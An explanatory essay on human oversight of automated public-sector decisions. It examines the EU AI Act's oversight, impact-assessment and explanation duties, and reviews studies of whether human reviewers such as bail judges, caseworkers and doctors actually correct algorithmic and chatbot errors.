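The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, binds companies as well as public bodies, whereas Canada's directive binds only government departments. The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If Ms Varga's city buys its scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, is both.

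The Act turns the claim to a final human say into a duty of human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can supervise it, and the deployer must appoint suitable people to do so. These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the first of them will take effect on 2 December 2027.

### Which public decisions count as high-risk

The Act applies to software only if it is an AI system, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every automated decision-making system is one. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people but includes some systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge, so an expert system may or may not qualify. The city's four benefit rules are probably too simple to qualify, so the Act would not require anyone to oversee the refusals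 they produce, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include AI that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). The Commission published draft guidelines on the list on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

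In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a summary of the draft, one example of a high-risk system is a score that predicts fraud or long-term dependency among applicants for social housing. The city's overpayment model is very similar. A system that only recommends a decision on unemployment benefit is also high-risk, so the caseworker's signature does not change the classification. A system that flags applications for a human investigator is high-risk too, since a flag can delay or suspend a payment. On this reading, Smart Check would have been high-risk, although Amsterdam's register entry stressed that there was no automated decision-making.

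The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the application is not. The European Commission would also exempt software that summarises medical reports, as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a case handler with four minutes per file may read only the summary, and the Act does not require anyone to design exempt software for oversight.

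In education, the list covers AI that decides on admissions, evaluates what students have learned, assesses what level of education they can enter or monitors tests for cheating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a British case from 2020, in which the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS staff note that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

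For policing, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of a score that estimates whether a detained young suspect will reoffend. The score is high-risk even though officials weigh it with other information and make the final decision. Tools that assess the reliability of evidence are also high-risk, but software that predicts burglaries in a neighbourhood without linking them to individuals is not. The Act prohibits using only a profile or personality assessment to predict that someone will commit a crime, a rule that resembles the French law of 1978.

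According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, court software that drafts judgments is high-risk, but software that only transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload is not. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision in court must remain a human activity. This is the Act's clearest statement of a final human say, but the articles do not repeat it as a rule.

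### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

The provider can build a safeguard into the system, where technically feasible, specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The supplier of the city's model could display the recorded income beside the score, or it could tell the city to have caseworkers compare the score's input data with the payslip. The second option costs the supplier almost nothing but takes part of the caseworker's four minutes.

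The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
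- intervene or stop it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In the case of Ms Varga, whose travel refund the payroll feed counted as wages, the caseworker's ability to understand the system and interpret its score matters most. A caseworker who sees only "78, refuse" can override the score but cannot judge whether she should.

The EDPS would like systems to detect cases they cannot handle reliably and pass them to a person. One of its examples is a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income an applicant declared. Such a system would have stopped at the difference between €1,700 and €1,400 and alerted a caseworker. Article 14 allows providers to build in such a handover but does not require it.

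The Act names automation bias but only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and a warning in the manual might be enough. The EDPS goes further, recommending that organisations treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and that the screen make people think critically about the output.

The power to override comes closest to a final human say, since the overseer can reject any result. But Article 14 does not require the overseer to review every result. If the software sends out refusals automatically while one official monitors the flow, the official does not have to open each file. Article 14 therefore accepts what Baum and Laux call a switch, without requiring what they call a gate.

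The meaning of a "safe state" is also unclear for a benefits system. Stopping a faulty model prevents further wrong refusals, but applicants still need their rent money, so stopping it is safe only if the city has kept enough staff to decide claims by hand.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using software to identify passers-by by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport.

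Suppose the software wrongly matches 100 passers-by with wanted people, and a single checker would confirm 20 of these matches. If two checkers make mistakes independently, both will confirm only about four. But if the same blurred picture misleads them both, or the second has already seen the first one's verdict, the number could be close to 20. This is presumably why the Act requires them to check "separately".

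The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could leave the rule protecting few people, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology.

Another provision partly fills this gap. Police who use such software on recorded footage may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. When they search for a particular suspect, they must also request authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect based on objective facts. The rule on adverse decisions is a ban, but a single officer's signature could be enough for a decision to no longer count as "solely" automated.

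### The people who do the overseeing

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, so a city that deploys a system decides how many files a caseworker has to clear in a day.

The EDPS paper gives an example from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job-seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

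Article 26 would probably have made the ban on overrides unlawful. Whether it would have reduced the workload is less certain, since "necessary support" could mean more time per case or just a telephone helpline.

The Act covers the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight unevenly:

| What the overseer needs | Closest rule in the Act | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A means to override the system | Article 14: disregard, override, reverse, stop | Each override takes ten minutes of paperwork |
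| Information to judge the output | Article 14: understand and interpret | She has four minutes to read it |
| Freedom to disagree | Article 26: authority and support | Her manager resents overrides that slow the work |
| Intentions that fit the job | None | Her targets reward speed |

The last condition is the hardest to put into law, because regulation cannot make a caseworker care about Ms Varga's rent. But it can address the caseworker's incentives, such as the pressure for speed that undermined oversight in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The EDPS recommends sufficient time for review, stable working conditions and assurance that staff will not suffer for overriding the system. Article 26 does not expressly mention any of these.

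### From the manual to the applicant

Oversight under the Act depends on the instructions for use. The provider must supply them, including a description of the system's accuracy and the oversight measures, and the deployer must follow them. The instructions therefore help to establish who is accountable. If they require caseworkers to compare the recorded income with the payslip and the city skips this step, the city is at fault. If they leave out the fact that payroll data can include refunds, Ms Varga's lawyer could argue that the provider failed to disclose a known limitation.

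The city must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A travel refund is arguably not relevant to income, but Article 26 does not mention accuracy, which the GDPR requires separately.

The system must keep logs automatically, and the deployer has to store those under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A log could show that the model received an income figure of €1,700 and that the caseworker accepted the score after 40 seconds. If a tribunal hears the case ten months after the refusal, a city that kept its logs for only six months may already have deleted this evidence.

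Before first using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Credit scorers and life and health insurers have the same duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It also describes how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain.

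The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but Article 27 does not require the authority's approval. The city could therefore report that caseworkers have four minutes per file and still use the system. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so member states may require more thorough assessments from their authorities. They cannot add to providers' duties, which are the same across the EU. On this view, a country could make its cities justify the time they allow for each file, but could not make suppliers redesign the screen.

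Providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and an authority may not use a system it finds to be unregistered. The public can read most entries, which should include a summary of the authority's impact assessment. This partly achieves the compulsory registration that Bagchi wanted, but it covers only high-risk systems, and entries on policing, migration and border control are in a section closed to the public.

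Finally, a deployer must inform people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. This includes cases where the system produces a score and a caseworker signs off on it. With this notice, Ms Varga would no longer assume that an official had just read her payslip. The preamble adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. Different rules govern what the police must disclose.

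### An explanation but no human decision

Most of these duties run between companies and authorities. Article 86, by contrast, gives a right to the person affected. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies in these circumstances:

- The deployer has taken a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
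- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the right's practical effect. But the right closes a gap in the GDPR, which does not guarantee an explanation once a caseworker has really weighed the evidence. Article 86 is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so Ms Varga would be entitled to an explanation in that case too.

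Whether the explanation would help her depends on what counts as a "main element". The recorded income should qualify, but a city could try to say only "your income and housing data". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer". If a credit agency runs the scoring system and a bank refuses the loan, the bank may not be the deployer, which would leave the refusal outside Article 86. An applicant in that position would do better to rely on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment, which treats the score itself as a decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

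Neither Article 86 nor Article 14 entitles anyone to a human decision. Article 86 requires only an explanation. If the city explains clearly that its software refused the application at a score of 78, it has complied with Article 86, even if no person ever reads the file. Article 14 governs how providers design products. It gives powers to the overseer and does not mention requests from the applicant.

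The Act does not generally prohibit fully automated decisions either. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a system that itself generates the decision on someone's eligibility for social benefits as high-risk, not prohibited. Ms Varga still has to use Article 22 of the GDPR or an ordinary appeal to get a human decision. Under the AI Act she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can act against the system, but its role is not to award her €140 a month. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

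### What applies now and what has to wait

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 14, 26 and 27. The amending law is separate from the pending proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

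| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
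| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under the rule on interacting with AI, Ms Varga should now know when the city's helpdesk is a chatbot, but the rule does not require anyone to tell her that a model has scored her application. The omnibus also weakened the general rule on staff training. Organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, not ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The stricter duty to give overseers the necessary training remains in Article 26, which does not apply yet.

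The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. Someone refused a benefit today could argue that the article already applies, since it refers directly to the list in Annex III. The city could reply that nothing on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules start in December 2027. It could also point out that the Act covers high-risk systems launched before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The city's reply seems stronger, so a refused applicant cannot count on Article 86 yet.

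Under the rule on older systems, a bank that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the new requirements. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems have not changed. According to the European Parliament and Council, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market, so the rule also covers copies sold later as long as the design stays the same. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to put off improvements, including a better screen for caseworkers.

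Delayed technical standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. These standards turn the Act's general wording into specifications, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume it meets the corresponding requirement. When lawmakers adopted the omnibus in July 2026, they said the standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities were all behind schedule. They asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time".

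### How good does oversight have to be?

The Act requires effective oversight without defining what makes it effective. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about human oversight may create duties that are "unclear or insufficiently detailed". It does not direct this warning at a particular article and disclaims any legal interpretation, but the description fits Article 14 well. Even if a supplier provided all five abilities and the city trained its staff, the caseworkers might still miss all 50 misread refunds.

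*EU AI Act human oversight*, a page on an independent reference site, replies to an earlier complaint that Article 14 gives little detail on what overseers must do. It notes that the complaint concerned the Commission's 2021 proposal, and that the final Act lists five abilities overseers should have and makes deployers responsible for their competence, training, authority and support. The reply is only partly convincing, because the proposal already contained a very similar list. The real addition is the duty on deployers, which also describes what overseers should have without setting a standard for what they achieve.

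A better defence is that one article has to cover exam software, asylum cases and credit scores, so a fixed number of minutes per file would make little sense. The EDPS itself observes that checking whether a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. On this view, the details belong in standards and guidelines, which can differ by sector. The omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. However, this defence depends on those guidelines and the standards, which nobody can check until they exist.

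The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and its practical proposals include auditing and sampling. The city could apply this definition without waiting for the EU to act, by adding 20 old files with known errors to the caseworkers' queue each month and counting how many they catch. If they catch two, the city has little reason to call its oversight effective, even if the screen and the training are good. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test.

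## Whether human reviewers correct algorithmic mistakes

Green surveyed 41 policies that assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and he argues that most research contradicts this assumption. Giving officials discretion helps only if they know when to use it, and in most studies people rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Policies that ask for "meaningful" input have the same weakness. If a city mixed files with known errors into its caseworkers' queue, Green would expect the caseworkers to miss many of the errors.

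Green thinks the task itself is the main problem. An authority usually buys a model because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging a prediction is harder than making one, so their new job is harder than their old one.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make poor systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that may not change any sentence has no use.

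Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers who had handled the case. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who bought and sold the system responsible.

Studies published since his 2022 article support much of what he wrote about missed errors, but they also include cases where people and software did better together.

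### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. The first is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker with a payslip for €1,400 in front of her refuses Ms Varga's housing benefit because the screen shows a score of 78. The second is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, as when the caseworker never opens a file that needs attention because the model gave it a low score.

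In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect the reading of mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their figure still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

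In experiments on predicting crime, people often ignore an algorithm's advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes one experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. It also describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which a risk score made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no gain in accuracy from the same experiment. The review's account is more plausible, because Green himself writes that advice can improve people's predictions even though they usually misjudge when to depart from it.

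The difference may lie in the task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists. In prediction they have mostly found the opposite, "algorithm aversion", because even a good model is often wrong and people lose faith in it. The housing office is diagnosing when it checks whether Ms Varga earns €1,400 or €1,700, and predicting when it estimates the risk of a later overpayment.

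### Child-welfare workers and bail judges

Since 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For the highest-risk cases, the software recommends an investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied a period when workers saw incorrect scores because a technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros.

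The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Most of the errors were small, so the study does not show how they would have coped with a system that made large errors. Green mentions this result as an exception.

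*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) later reported a larger exception, from a randomised trial with 4,681 reported families and about 170 child-protection workers in the United States. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those cases and were free to ignore it. Children in families whose score was available later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

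The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed. By the paper's estimate, teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. This had to be estimated because letting software decide by itself was neither legal nor practical, so it is less certain than the hospital figures.

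Judges have done worse at correcting algorithmic mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They rejected 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

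To test whether the overrides helped, the study had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the study could base this estimate on the records of more lenient judges. It then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency would not count as a mistake.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, such as mental health and drug problems. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, and became harsher after an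 unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a violent crime.

The first randomised field trial of a bail score found no clear effect in either direction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) developed a way to use such trials to compare decisions made by a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, the court followed the score 70 per cent of the time, and error rates were nearly the same with and without it. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

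In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The child-protection teams are an exception, possibly because they knew things that the score didn't take into account.

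### Caseworkers and doctors with chatbots

More recent trials use language models, which give advice in fluent sentences instead of a number. The trial closest to the housing office is reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). In mid-2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions, and the researchers decided in advance which would be wrong.

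Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49 per cent of questions correctly. Those with a nearly perfect chatbot answered 76 per cent correctly, but would have done better by following it every time. On a subset of harder questions, caseworkers without suggestions got 38 per cent right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered unaided. How accurate the caseworkers thought their chatbot was had almost no relation to its real accuracy.

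These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. Officials who apply one set of rules every day might catch more errors. Still, the result is evidence that professional experience does not provide enough protection.

Training in AI does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to half of the doctors, who scored significantly lower than the rest.

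How doctors and software work together matters more than earlier trials suggested. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model alone scored far higher than they did. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and pointed out disagreements. The doctors' scores rose from 75 per cent to between 82 and 85 per cent. The model alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly higher. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the software would probably contribute more today.

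Outside the laboratory, doctors may copy less than these trials imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients and prepared a report for the specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish notes written by doctors who had received the report from notes written by doctors who had not. This suggests little copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have noticed an error in the report.

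### When review lowers total error

A reviewer can remove errors and add new ones. Whether review helps depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of the system's results that are wrong;
- *c*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects;
- *w*, the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Suppose an algorithm gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct results. After review, the share of wrong results is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, which is the errors the reviewer missed plus the errors the reviewer added. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, so *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.

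Suppose a reviewer checks all 1,000 of the city's refusals, of which 50 are wrong because of misread refunds. She catches 60 per cent of the errors, or 30. If she also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, she adds 19 errors, and the total number of errors falls from 50 to 39. If she overturns 4 per cent, she adds 38, and the total rises to 58. Her review reduces the total only if she overturns less than about 3.2 per cent of the correct refusals.

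| Wrong refusals before review | Errors caught | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 60% | 4% | 58 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 22 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 4 |

The same reviewer who improves the accuracy of a mediocre system reduces the accuracy of a good one. Once the city repairs the payroll feed and only five refusals in 1,000 are wrong, she improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 0.3 per cent of the correct refusals.

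In the food-stamp trial, caseworkers answering the harder questions were right 18.5 per cent of the time after a wrong chatbot suggestion and wrong 27 per cent of the time after a correct one. As a rough guide, these rates imply that caseworkers' involvement would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong on more than 59 per cent of the questions. If the chatbot was wrong 15 per cent of the time, caseworkers would be wrong about 35 per cent of the time.

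This is too pessimistic for the housing office, because checking an income against a payslip is much easier than answering those questions. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but wrongly refusing a household its rent money is arguably worse than wrongly paying another household €140. If the city counts a wrongful refusal as five times as bad, the reviewer in the first example could overturn almost 16 per cent of the correct refusals before she did more harm than good.

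The results also depend on who gets a review. If half of the 50 wrongly refused households ask for one, but only 75 of the other 950 do, a quarter of the files the reviewer sees contain an error. She could then overturn up to 20 per cent of the correct refusals among them and still break even. Human review on request therefore makes good use of the reviewer's time when people know that something is wrong, but it doesn't help the 25 wrongly refused households that never ask.

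### What helps reviewers

More time should help reviewers catch mistakes, but the evidence is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on software. In the food-stamp trial, caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they did not use the chatbot's help to free up time for checking. More than a third failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept their answers in the results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work.

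Reviewers need the authority to override, but the bail judges show that this is far from enough. They could reject any recommendation, and most did so badly. What happens to people who disagree with the software may matter more. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a change under which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent, probably because the recommendation protected the judge from blame if the defendant reoffended. A caseworker has a similar motive to agree with "78, refuse". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

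Rewards for accuracy may help as well. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for correct answers were more likely to override AI advice, and their accuracy improved. AI advice also made people less willing to admit they did not know, and the money did not fully undo this. A caseworker who has just read a confident answer may see no need to admit uncertainty and ask for the payslip.

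Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch algorithmic mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which a more transparent model made errors harder to spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a more recent review of AI in medical education, also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. That is a reason to show the caseworker a fact she can check, such as "recorded income €1,700", before explaining how the model weighs 15 factors.

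A popular proposal, which Green considers promising, is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the software's. The evidence from doctors is less clear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first did no better overall than those who saw the model's answer first, and they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that the model was given the doctor's answer, which influenced its own. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 per cent when the model did. For the two opinions to be independent, neither side can see the other's answer before giving its own. The model was also usually right, so seeing its answer early was an advantage. If a model is often wrong, seeing its answer early could be a disadvantage.

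Telling people when to be suspicious produces the clearest gain. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Three other AI models supplied these ratings, so part of the oversight came from software.

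To show whether officials correct a system's mistakes, a city would have to publish how many of their overrides turned out to be right, and check some of the cases where the caseworker agreed with the system. Publishing only the override rate would not be enough, because Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for similar defendants. Checking decisions is easier for housing benefit than for bail, because a second look at the payslip usually shows whether the decision was right.

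### Proof before purchase

Green proposes that an agency justify, in two stages, both the algorithm and its human oversight before using either. He does not want algorithms to decide alone.

First, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm may largely decide matters that follow fixed rules. If the decision calls for discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In cases in between, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

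The agency also has to test how people work with the system. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring how officials use the system, including whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

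None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test. His proposal would put the burden on the city rather than Ms Varga, and make the head of the housing department answer for buying a system that caseworkers cannot realistically supervise.

Green's proposal has two weaknesses. First, people may not keep behaving as they did in a test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk score and then drifted back to their old habits, so the monitoring matters as much as the approval. Second, the proposal defaults to human judgement, which does not have to pass any test. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased. A fairer rule would test the existing procedure on the same files and publish both results.

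### Huq's objections and the replies

If accuracy were the only reason for a final human say, the right would depend on whether human review improved accuracy in each office. Huq rejected accuracy as a ground for a general right, along with people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, their claim to be treated as individuals, and harm to others.

The bail study supports his view on accuracy, while the child-protection trial supports only a particular kind of human involvement. But his alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, does not cover errors in one person's data. A model is statistically well calibrated if its risk scores match actual outcomes, so that about 78 per cent of the files it rates at 78 per cent risk turn out badly. A model can meet that standard overall and still use the wrong income to score Ms Varga. She needs a correct decision in her own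 case, so a right to good calibration would have to include a way to correct individual data.

Defenders of a human decision reply that software sorts people into groups, whereas justice requires someone to consider the individual. Green agrees with Huq that a general right may be unwise, but cites the philosopher Reuben Binns for the view that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement need a person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that a judge may need to override a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. It also describes a finding that a simple decision tree with a few cues can accurately reproduce British bail decisions, which suggests that judges may not often treat people as individuals, even if they are able to.

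Being heard is a separate reason to want a human decision, but a human decision does not guarantee it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. These defendants all received a human decision, but being heard also requires a right to speak before the decision is made, to a person who is still willing to change their mind.

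Mercy means sparing someone a result that the rules correctly produce. Under the error formula, mercy would count as a mistake because the reviewer overturns a correct result, so accuracy cannot be the right measure of it. But mercy can be unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in which judges departed from the algorithm's advice in favour of some defendants because of age, marital status or employment, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. A right to ask for mercy would therefore need written reasons and some comparison between cases.

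The argument from dignity is harder to test. Shany argues that access to another human confirms a person's standing, and Green cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. Huq's supporters can reply that such feelings may fade as people get used to the technology, but this doesn't fully answer Shany's argument, which concerns a person's status as well as their feelings.

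Someone can be answerable without a human deciding each case, since the head of the housing department can answer for the software. Defenders of human review can reply that an official who has read the file can explain a particular refusal, which the head of the department cannot. This is a good argument for human review only if the reviewer has read the file.

### When the software is better than the specialist

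As systems become better than the people who supervise them, the accuracy argument for human review weakens, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to overturn a correct result. Reviewers can still help when they know facts the software lacks. Today, for example, a caseworker may be the only one to notice a travel refund on a payslip. But a system that reads the payslip and asks Ms Varga about the extra €300 would remove that advantage too.

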